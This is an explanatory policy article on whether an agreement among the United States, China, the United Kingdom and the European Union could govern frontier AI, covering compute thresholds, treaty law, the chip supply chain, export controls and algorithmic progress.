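# Binding the United States, China, the United Kingdom and the European Union to frontier AI agreements: the argument from concentration

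## What does the concentration argument claim?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Few companies do that work, and most of it happens in the United States and China. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have proposed international agreements to control it. Many of these proposals rely on the concentration argument, which holds that because so few places build the technology, governments need to bind only those places. The four-party version holds that an agreement among the United States, China, the United Kingdom and the European Union would cover nearly all frontier AI, and that no agreement can work without them.

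### Why governments look at the training run

Developers train a model by running specialised chips for weeks or months while software adjusts the model's internal numbers to fit huge quantities of data. Engineers measure the computing power used ("compute") in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, defined frontier AI largely by compute, as models that are trained with more of it than any before them and that may also threaten national security. By his figures, OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2×10²¹ FLOP to train and GPT-4 took about 2×10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. He thought another increase of that size was possible by 2030. It would need tens of millions of top-end chips and 5 gigawatts of power, roughly what a city of a million people uses.

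Frontier AI models are trained in large data centres. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", a phrase taken from earlier work on compute governance. An inspector can find a large data centre, a government can keep chips from a buyer, and both can calculate how much computing a given stock of chips can do. Algorithms have none of these properties, since they can fit on a memory stick.

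Regulators would rather act on what a model can do, but as Belfield points out, developers often learn that only after training, when someone may already have stolen or released the model. So lawmakers use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which extra rules apply. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ FLOP. This rough filter works because more compute has tended to produce more capable models, a pattern that could weaken. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so any fixed threshold becomes outdated.

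### Harms that cross borders

The case for international rules, rather than national rules alone, starts from harms that would cross borders. Scholefield and colleagues list cyberattacks, help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and the possibility that people lose control of an AI system. A pathogen designed with a model's help would spread regardless of where the developer trained the model. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), accept that a handful of countries develop advanced AI, but add that countries cannot easily keep access to many of the models within their borders.

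Competition is a separate reason for an agreement. A government that slows its own companies may lose the lead to a rival, and each government knows the others face the same risk, so all of them have reason to skimp on safety. Checking compliance also requires cooperation, because the hardware supply chain runs through many countries and no single state can track the chips through all of it.

Experts disagree about how grave the danger is. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, regard human extinction as a plausible outcome of AI far more capable than people. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad result if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Scholefield and colleagues report that experts disagree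 about the likelihood and timing of such scenarios. A reader who thinks them remote can still care about cyberattacks, but will want a much less restrictive agreement.

### The premises and the two conclusions

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The gravest risks from AI come from frontier models.
2. Developers build frontier models in only a few jurisdictions.
3. A government can bind those who build on its territory or under its law.
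4. So an agreement that binds those few jurisdictions covers the risk.

The opening premise is about the severity of the risks, but Scholefield and colleagues exclude job losses, environmental damage and global inequality from their review because the agreements they discuss would not directly address these problems.

The concentration argument relies on where frontier AI is developed now. A treaty has to last, so the argument also depends on development staying there after the rules start to restrict it. If restricted work moves to countries outside the agreement, which is usually called leakage, the premise can be true when the treaty is signed and false three years later.

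Belfield's argument about government power covers both training runs within a state's territory and those by companies headquartered there. The US government may therefore still be able to regulate an American company that trains a model in a foreign data centre. But "can bind" refers only to power, and a government that has the power to regulate its leading companies may not want to use it.

People who argue from concentration usually want to show both that an agreement among the four parties would be sufficient and that each of the four is necessary. These claims are easy to confuse, but either can be false while the other is true. Suppose all four sign and comply, and a well-funded laboratory then assembles the chips in a fifth country. The agreement was not sufficient, but it may still be true that no deal could have worked without the United States. Or suppose the agreement succeeds,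 but would have succeeded just as well without one of the smaller developers among them. In that case the four were sufficient, but not all of them were necessary.

The numbered steps also leave out a condition. A jurisdiction that hosts some frontier development is necessary only if the agreement would fail without it, either because its developers could reach the dangerous capabilities on their own, because the other parties would refuse to hold back while it carried on, or because it controls something the others need for enforcement.

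Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China stopped together but enforced the halt nowhere else, they estimate that the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. These estimates are evidence that an agreement needs China, and that the two countries are not enough by themselves, at least for a halt meant to last decades. The estimates are loose, and the gap between second and third place could change quickly in either direction. They also show that how many countries are enough depends on what the agreement is for. An agreement to report accidents loses little if a country with a small AI industry ignores it, but an agreement never to build a certain kind of system fails as soon as anyone builds one.

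### What makes an agreement binding

A binding agreement creates obligations under international law. The standard rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Article 2 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title, so a document called an accord can be binding. Under Article 26, every treaty in force is "binding upon the parties to it", and they must perform it in good faith. The parties must have intended to create legal rights and duties. This is the leading element of the four-part test in the Samoa Ombudsman's *NHRI Infosheet 22 Key definitions* (2022), a plain summary of United Nations material.

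The same test admits international organisations with treaty-making power as well as states, which matters because the European Union is not a state. The 1969 convention applies only to treaties between states, and the United Nations produced a companion convention in 1986 for treaties that involve organisations.

Recent agreements between the United States and China fall short. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) describes both as voluntary confidence-building measures without enforcement or verification. In November, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military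 SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the point ("SI", for super intelligence, is the American government's new official term for AI). Oral agreements can bind if the parties intend them to, as the World Intellectual Property Organization explains, but without a text it is very hard for anyone else to establish that intention.

A treaty usually becomes binding in stages. Signing normally leaves a state free to walk away. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, signature signals willingness to continue and qualifies the state to ratify. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, however, a signatory must not defeat the treaty's purpose before deciding whether to join. A state that signed a cap on training compute and then rushed through one enormous run before ratifying would arguably breach this duty. In some treaties,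 states agree that signature alone will bind them.

Ratification is the act by which a state consents to be bound by a treaty. Governments use the interval after signature to win approval at home and pass whatever laws the treaty requires. A ratified treaty enters into force when its own terms provide or, if it has no such terms, when all the negotiating states have consented, under Article 24. In an agreement among four, this default would let any one of them hold up the rest by failing to ratify, so each would be legally necessary, whatever its weight in AI. A clause that brings the treaty into force on, say, American and Chinese ratification would remove that veto for the United Kingdom and the European Union.

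A state is party to a treaty only if it has consented to it and the treaty is in force for it. The commentary on Article 36 of the UN Watercourses Convention compares a treaty to a contract, which is in force only for those who have agreed to it. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without its consent. If the four ban a kind of training run by treaty, a fifth country that has not consented does not breach the treaty by hosting one.

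Private corporations develop most advanced AI, but they are not parties to an agreement of this kind. The treaty binds the state, the state passes a law or uses powers it already has, and a regulator applies those powers to the developer. Scholefield and colleagues therefore leave enforcement to the states, including halting a model's development. Article 27 bars a state from using its domestic law as an excuse for not performing a treaty. But if a legislature ratifies the treaty and never passes the implementing act, the state is in breach, while its developers may still be acting lawfully at home.

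Governments can also make agreements directly with the companies, which is quicker but produces much weaker commitments. In September 2026, executives of six American technology companies signed a White House accord on safety oversight. President Trump called it morally binding, but the one-page text creates no enforceable federal requirements, according to a report summarised in IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. The accord also gives other states no legal claim against the companies or the US government.

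### Who has argued from concentration

Early proposals for governing AI borrowed from nuclear control. In spring 2023, three cofounders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called for an equivalent of the IAEA for superintelligence work, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon backed the idea. Klein and Patrick, who recount this, judged in March 2024 that the search for a single institution had already faded. They expected overlapping bodies and non-binding declarations instead, and thought treaties impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term. Their objection is about politics and speed, so it would apply even if all frontier laboratories were in one place.

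In September 2024, Belfield answered the practical half of this scepticism by arguing that international governance can concentrate on 5 to 10 of the world's biggest companies, because nobody else can afford a frontier training run. He found that the chip supply chain has fewer manufacturers at many steps than the nuclear one. Each of the sensitive goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. With so few suppliers, governments can also offer access to advanced chips in exchange for accepting oversight. Belfield acknowledged that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if more compute stopped yielding better models, algorithms improved sharply, or developers learned to spread training across many sites.

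The next two works focus on states rather than companies. In March 2025 Scholefield and colleagues reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and recommended a conditional treaty of their own, which would allow development above a compute threshold only under audit. They wrote that it would need the United States and China among its parties to be effective. In November 2025 Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, called the same two countries essential because they are the leading powers and most frontier development takes place there. For them, concentration is a reason to start negotiations with these two, but a halt must extend to all countries. They hold that a determined coalition led by the United States and China could draw in nearly all the others, or suppress AI development in those that refused.

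Others choose different parties. PauseAI, a campaign group, wants the United States and China first and the European Union after them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes an agreement among NATO members and China that leaves out some states with weaker but not negligible AI development. He expects the signatories to press those states to join, but excludes them to test a deliberately pessimistic scenario. NATO includes the United Kingdom and most EU countries, but not the European Union itself, which wrote the AI Act.

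None of these authors proposes a treaty with exactly these four parties. The closest is Belfield, who named the United States, China, the EU and the UK as the places where frontier AI regulation had become government policy. The places that regulate frontier AI may differ from those that build it. Klein and Patrick, writing six months earlier about countries pursuing their own regulatory models, listed India as the fourth instead of the United Kingdom. Two-country proposals are based mainly on the parties' capability and power. A four-party treaty needs other grounds for including Britain and the European Union, such as the laws they can write, the markets they control, or their hold on some part of the supply chain.

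## Where is frontier AI developed, and why there?

A government may have leverage over a frontier developer because the developer is headquartered there, its data centre is on the country's territory, one of the country's companies owns the chips, or the country's factories make something essential to the industry. These forms of leverage often belong to different governments. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) divided the AI supply chain into 137 positions that a country can occupy, and counted those held by its companies separately from those on its territory. Swiss companies account for nine positions, but only one is on Swiss territory. Vietnam has the opposite pattern, with one position for its companies and four on its territory. Liu and Turobov add that neither kind of position is enough to give a government control.

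### Where the developers are

Frontier AI developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai in China. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg added up the training compute of each year's notable models, using estimates from Epoch AI, a San Francisco research group that supplies many of the public figures on this subject. The United States and China together account for nearly all of the total. This counts only models that Epoch AI has selected and whose compute it can estimate, so it would miss a model trained in secret.

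Britain has one laboratory at this level, Google DeepMind, which has its head office in London. Google, an American company, bought it in 2014 and supplies its money and chips. The UK government can regulate what DeepMind's staff do in London, but it cannot make Google keep the work there.

The EU's leading developer is Mistral, an independent French company that three researchers founded in 2023. If American and Chinese models use nearly all frontier training compute, Mistral's share must be tiny.

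### Where the chips stand

Epoch AI also estimates where the world's AI chips end up, using customs records and data on domestic production. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Britain, the EU and all other countries share the remaining 18% or so. Epoch AI last updated this database on 12 November 2026.

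The American share of new computing power is rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter's account of the same data, puts it at 60% to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China's share of the chips, 18%, was nearly twice its share of the computing power because its chips are weaker on average.

Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference, but the records cannot prove it.

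Many articles still quote Epoch AI's figures for May 2025, which put three-quarters of the world's computing clusters, measured by performance, in the United States and 15% in China. These figures come from a partial list of large clusters. *Compute Power by Geography*, a map of the list on the personal website Visuals for Humans, counted 786 clusters, but only 482 had a confirmed location and known performance. Among those 482, China's share was 10.8%, so the result depends heavily on which clusters one includes. The Federal Reserve (2026) used the same data and warned that the Chinese figures are lower bounds. A chart by the bank MUFG, *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), puts the EU below 5%, but it repeats the 75% and 15% for the United States and China and probably has the same weaknesses.

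One Chinese site gives a better sense of scale. Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer, runs a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia that is among the largest in the country. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, bought satellite images and estimated the site's power capacity from the cooling units they could see. They then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips it probably contains. They arrived at about 113,000 chips in operation, with the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s. (The H100 is a chip from 2022, and analysts use "H100-equivalents" to compare stocks of different chips.)

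SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power as Huawei's Horinger site. The estimate for Horinger has a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, and even the top of that range is an eighth of Colossus 2's computing power. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data centre hubs and found two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

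### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This is close to the 72% of compute that has gone to the United States, but the first figure counts chips by owner and the second by location. For example, Colossus 2 is in Tennessee but belongs to none of the five, while Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle have all invested in data centres in Malaysia.

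The total for all American companies must be higher than 71%, because smaller American cloud companies such as CoreWeave also own large numbers of chips. But the data leave out chips smuggled into China, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, so China's holdings are larger than they appear.

Most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. At Abilene in Texas, for example, the plan in 2025 was for Oracle to lease a huge cluster and sublease it to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI. A rule for chip owners would therefore apply first to cloud companies, and regulators would have to ask them who their customers are.

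Governments own very little of this hardware. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for projects that governments outside the United States support in their national interest, and these made up around 15% of its AI sales in 2025. Even in these projects, companies seem to own most of the chips, according to Epoch AI.

### Who makes the chips

An AI chip passes through several countries before it reaches a data centre. Nvidia, in California, designs most AI chips and has over 80% of the market, according to MUFG. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. It needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines for the finest circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked so that it can supply data fast enough to keep them from sitting idle. Most of this memory comes from two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung. TSMC joins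 the parts into a package. Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron then build most of the world's AI servers, according to Tom's Hardware.

Taiwan accounts for 92% of leading-edge chip production and South Korea for about 88% of high-bandwidth memory, according to rough figures in Closelook's market analysis *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026). Japanese companies supply over 90% of photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that chipmakers use to print circuits. Demand for these goods is growing fast. Insurance Business reports in *US AI imports surge, report finds* that South Korea's exports of AI-related products were 105% higher in the first two months of 2026 than a year earlier, and Taiwan's were 62% higher.

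The four are much weaker as a group on this measure. The United States leads in chip design and the EU has ASML, but most advanced chips are made in places that would not be parties to the agreement. China's Huawei designs chips, but Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. China is stronger in raw materials. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that China has some 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires, and that more than 5% of the equipment and materials American chipmakers buy originate there.

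The compute and ownership figures in this table are Epoch AI's, except for the EU estimate, which is MUFG's.

| | Leading developers | Share of AI compute since 2022, by location | Ownership of AI compute, end of 2025 | Role in making chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI | 72% | 71% in five companies, plus smaller owners | Designs most AI chips |
| China | Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai | About 10% | Part of the other 29%, not counting smuggled chips | Huawei's chips; about 90% of the rare earths |
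| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind (American owner) | Part of the remaining 18% | Part of the other 29% | No leading-edge production |
| European Union | Mistral | Part of the remaining 18%; under 5% in an older estimate | Part of the other 29% | ASML's lithography machines |
| Rest of the world | None comparable | Part of the remaining 18% | Part of the other 29% | Taiwan: chips and servers; South Korea: memory; Japan: materials |

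Frontier AI development is spread very unequally across the four. The United States has about seven times as much compute on its territory as China, and China has at least twice as much as the whole EU if the older estimate is roughly right. Britain's place among the four depends on an American-owned laboratory. If an agreement weighted votes by compute, the United States and China would hold almost all of them, and the United States would hold far more than China.

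### How far behind China is

Estimates of the American lead over China in compute range from about sixfold to sixteenfold, partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI's figures for chips by location give a lead of about sevenfold. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* starts from a sixfold lead, comparing compute installed in the United States with everything Chinese firms can use, including what they rent abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates a sixteenfold lead in compute used for training.

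China's total computing power is hard to estimate. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* presented separate estimates by two writers. One counted every chip China could have bought, smuggled, made or rented, and the other calculated what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. Both reached roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents, a figure the article claims is accurate only to within an order of magnitude. By the autumn, the Institute for Progress put the total at 4.6 million and projected 8.8 million for 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Some of the increase is probably real, since China kept acquiring chips in the meantime, and some must come from the difference in method.

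American and Chinese models are much closer in performance than the two countries are in compute. On Arena, which ranks models by having people choose the better of two answers, the best American model in March 2026 was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with 1,503 points. The best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports this as a 2.7% gap, but a percentage means little on a scale with no natural zero. If Arena's points work like chess ratings, a 39-point lead means people would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Arena measures what users like, which may have little to do with dangerous capabilities. Developers in both countries have also released newer models since March.

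Time is a more useful measure for an agreement, because it shows how long one side could pause before the other caught up. Using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, the Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by about 6.5 months. It calculates that a sixteenfold advantage in training compute should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese developers recover roughly half of that through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. China rejects the American accusation that its companies do this aggressively. Some of that recovery may instead come from efficient engineering, since DeepSeek has built competitive models with fewer resources than its American rivals.

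This overall lag compares the best Chinese model with the best American one. It differs from the open-weight lag, which compares the best model that anyone can download with the best model of any kind, regardless of country. People often confuse the two because so many leading open-weight models are Chinese. But a Chinese company can keep its best model private, and companies elsewhere publish weights too, so either lag can change without the other.

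Estimates of China's lag also depend on the test used. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, an open-weight model from July 2026, ranked highly on public leaderboards, but a joint American and British assessment cited by Heffernan found it significantly below the newest American models in cyber capabilities. For an agreement about cyberattacks, China's lag may therefore be longer than the general index suggests.

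### Why the work happens in these places

Money explains a large part of the American lead. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the five big American cloud companies would spend about $764 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and related investment, against about $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. By Heffernan's figures, private investment in AI was even more lopsided in 2025, at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though Chinese state funds make that comparison less reliable.

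There has been no comparable boom outside the United States. Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble* (2026) found that investment in computers was still below its 2022 peak in the UK and had not accelerated rapidly in the EU or Japan. The largest American companies could pay for their first data centres with profits from older businesses, and AI revenue now helps pay for more. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

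A company with money still has to get chips. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, said in May that chip production limits how fast anyone can add AI compute, because new factories take years to build. Shortages favour buyers who can order early and in huge quantities. Google also has the advantage of designing its own chips, which it gets through the American company Broadcom. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 Google-designed chips with the computing power of 2 million H100s. That is more than twice the computing power of all the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make that year.

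Huawei will probably make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia's output should be equivalent to about 23 million H100s. American export controls (rules that forbid sales to certain buyers or require a license for them) hold Huawei back in two ways. China cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, so SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's chips, fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does for Nvidia's newest chips. China also cannot make enough high-bandwidth memory.

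Huawei avoided both problems for a while by using foreign parts. A teardown of its best 2025 chip found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, some of it from stockpiles. Epoch AI expects those stocks to run out this year. If Huawei has only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

These comparisons use each chip's rated arithmetic speed, which leaves out some of Huawei's strengths. Nvidia's best chip provides only about 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar as Huawei's, and the two may be level on memory speed per dollar. Huawei also connects 384 chips into one system, while Nvidia's standard rack connects 72. But Huawei's software is less mature, so its chips probably spend more time idle. Huawei's strengths don't come close to making up for the 25-fold difference in total output.

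Export controls have left China with fewer chips and pushed its companies towards irregular sources. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total. According to Epoch AI, researchers made two separate estimates, one from reports of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and one from the market for smuggled chips inside China. Every smuggled chip has to leave a supply chain and enter that market, so the two estimates should roughly agree, and they overlapped substantially.

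The other source is rented computing power, since a Chinese company can legally hire American chips in a foreign data centre and train its model from home. iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026) reports that the Institute for Progress expected such remote access to provide about 24% of China's compute by the end of 2026, with three-quarters of the data centres located in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk's newer estimate is about a fifth, rising to a third if one counts only clusters good enough to train the most advanced models, because rented chips tend to be in much larger clusters than those in China. These estimates are unsettled. In April the same newsletter had put remote access at more than a third of all Chinese compute.

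On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to close this route by requiring a licence to send chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more computing power than the equivalent of about 760 H100s, as ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* explains. The rule applies to firms whose ultimate parent is Chinese, wherever they operate. For now it does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese firm could still rent computing power there. ChinaTalk estimates that each additional 10% of China's rented compute that the rule blocks will set back China's supply of compute for frontier training by a little over a month by the end of 2028.

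Sales policy could have an even larger effect. Since January the US government has been willing to consider licences for Nvidia's H200, a better chip than anything Huawei makes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. Rhodium Group expects strict enforcement and an end to H200 licences to raise the American lead from sixfold to twelvefold in 2027. If Washington instead let Chinese firms rent from American cloud companies, the lead would peak at sevenfold in 2027 and fall to between threefold and fivefold by 2030. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on American policy, which an agreement could change.

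China has abundant electricity, while Western companies often have trouble getting enough. Chinese data centre developers are short of chips instead, and their weaker chips offset some of the country's advantage in electricity. With the same amount of power, a Chinese data centre would get only about 40% of the computing of an American one, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*.

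Skilled researchers are necessary too, but a shortage of them cannot explain why China is behind. According to Heffernan, China leads the world in AI papers, citations and patents. Britain has had world-class researchers at DeepMind for over a decade but still has no large developer of its own. Laboratories seem to be located where there is research talent but owned by whoever can pay for the chips.

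Governments influence most of these causes. The United States restricts which AI chips other countries can buy, and China supports the building of data centres through its national "East Data, West Computing" programme, which includes Horinger. In Europe, the largest project on Epoch AI's 2025 list was a planned French campus with investment from France and the United Arab Emirates. It would have a gigawatt of power, with around 500,000 chips in its first phase, and Mistral would be a user. It was due to open in 2028, by which time the frontier will have advanced again, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

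### Data centres outside the four

The Gulf states have announced some of the largest data centre projects in the world. Epoch AI's 2025 list includes a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build and run with American partners, and which would include a 1-gigawatt site for OpenAI. Saudi Arabia's Humain planned up to 500 megawatts. South Korea, already a vital supplier of memory chips, planned a 3-gigawatt data centre. By comparison, Horinger uses about 170 megawatts for its computers. The completion dates for these plans were very rough, mostly around 2030, and Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment. If the Gulf projects go ahead, frontier-scale training could take place outside the four jurisdictions, though largely under the control of American companies.

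AI chips are already running in Southeast Asia. The Malaysian state of Johor, across the strait from Singapore, offers cheap electricity and good connections to undersea cables. By ChinaTalk's count, three sites in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at data centres with likely Chinese tenants.

Singapore matters more for its companies. Megaspeed, which is based there, has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, and it once planned to rent space in a Malaysian data centre. American authorities are investigating it on suspicion of supplying Chinese customers. In a case like this, the owner is in Singapore, the data centre is in Malaysia, the chips were designed in the United States and made in Taiwan, and the user may be in China.

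The new American rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for buyers headquartered in the United States. Malaysia wants to help enforce the rule, but its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament on 1 December 2026 that the government did not know who was importing the chips and had asked Washington for a list (The Straits Times, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*).

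## Would agreement among the four be enough, and is each of them needed?

Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates and other countries outside the four have large numbers of AI chips. Whether they have enough to undermine an agreement depends on its compute threshold, which determines how many chips a forbidden training run needs.

### How many chips a forbidden run needs

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. Chips spend part of any training run waiting for data, so developers get perhaps 40% of that speed in practice. Over 100 days, one H100 therefore does about 3.5×10²¹ FLOP (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds). Dividing the total FLOP in a training run by this figure gives the number of chips needed to finish it in 100 days.

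| Training run | H100s needed for 100 days | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | About 36 standard eight-chip servers |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | The level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | Just over a third of Huawei's Horinger site |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | About a quarter of Colossus 2 |

A developer that trained for a year instead of 100 days would need fewer chips. About 8,000 would be enough for 10²⁶ FLOP, which Belfield described in 2024 as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny.

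Several places outside the four can probably manage a run of that size. Epoch AI's figures give China about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or about a tenth of the world total, which implies a total of very roughly 20 million. A country with 1% of that would have 200,000, enough for seven such runs at once. Chinese companies alone seem to rent several hundred thousand H100-equivalents in Southeast Asia, if the Institute for Progress is right about their use of foreign data centres. In the UAE, the first 200 megawatts of the Stargate cluster are due to open this year, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that would power about 130,000 H100s.

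A country's small share of AI computing can therefore be misleading. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that Britain, Germany and Japan now play marginal roles in AI computing. Yet one German public supercomputer, Jupiter, has 24,000 chips, nearly enough to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days.

At 10²⁴ FLOP, there is little point in listing the countries with enough chips, because the 290 needed cost perhaps $10 million, and many universities and mid-sized companies have that many or could buy them. Even the new American licensing rule for foreign data centres with Chinese customers starts at about 760 H100s, which could do 2.6×10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days.

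An agreement among the four would cover most places capable of 10²⁷ FLOP today, but it would miss several at 10²⁶ and many more at 10²⁴. American companies own or use many of the chips abroad, so the US government could still control some of what happens there. A government with enough chips also needs people who know how to train a frontier model, and few countries have them.

### How better algorithms lower the number

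These chip counts fall as algorithms and training data improve.

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. If the compute required falls by a factor of 3 each year, it will have fallen by a factor of 27 after three years, and 1,070 chips will be able to do what takes 29,000 today. If it falls by a factor of 6 each year, 134 chips will be enough.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Chips needed after three years | Time until 290 chips are enough |
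|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3,600 | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 1,070 | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 134 | 2.6 years |
| 10 times | 29 | 2 years |
| 60 times | Less than one | 1.1 years |

Researchers have not settled which row is right. The traditional estimate of algorithmic progress is about 3 times a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses it to calculate that a model needing 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need about 1,000 in 2024. The same computing power also gets about 1.3 times cheaper each year. In *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) cites estimates of algorithmic progress from 3 to 60 times a year.

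Anson Ho reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). His best guess for the rate is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50. The published estimates he collected range from 1.1 to 300, including their error bars. Companies rarely reveal their training compute, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so researchers often have to fit a trend to a handful of models. Ho reports that one of his own papers may have overestimated the rate by up to a factor of nine.

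With so few models, two releases close together can produce an absurd estimate of yearly progress. If a model released a month after another matches it with a fifth of the compute, the implied yearly gain is a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns about this figure.

The estimate of 60 comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which identifies the first model to reach each capability level and measures how quickly later models get there with less compute. A commenter objected that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 drive the result, because their developers used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. This objection weakens 60 as a measure of progress at the research frontier, but it matters less for a treaty, because an outside developer would benefit just as much from catching up with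 an inefficient model as with an efficient one.

The more serious challenge to all these rates is that small developers may not get the full benefit. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large training runs more than small ones. One was the switch from an older type of neural network, the LSTM, to the transformer, which all leading language models use. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. In the experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10¹⁶ FLOP.

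If that pattern holds, a country with a few hundred chips will gain more slowly than the table suggests. But the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the paper extrapolates from there to 10²³. Small developers can also use distillation, which saves them much of the work of finding good methods and data themselves.

Even at the slowest rate in the table, 2 times a year, the number of chips falls from 29,000 to 28 in a decade. A treaty with a fixed threshold might hold for a few years, but a longer one would have to lower the threshold repeatedly or restrict research.

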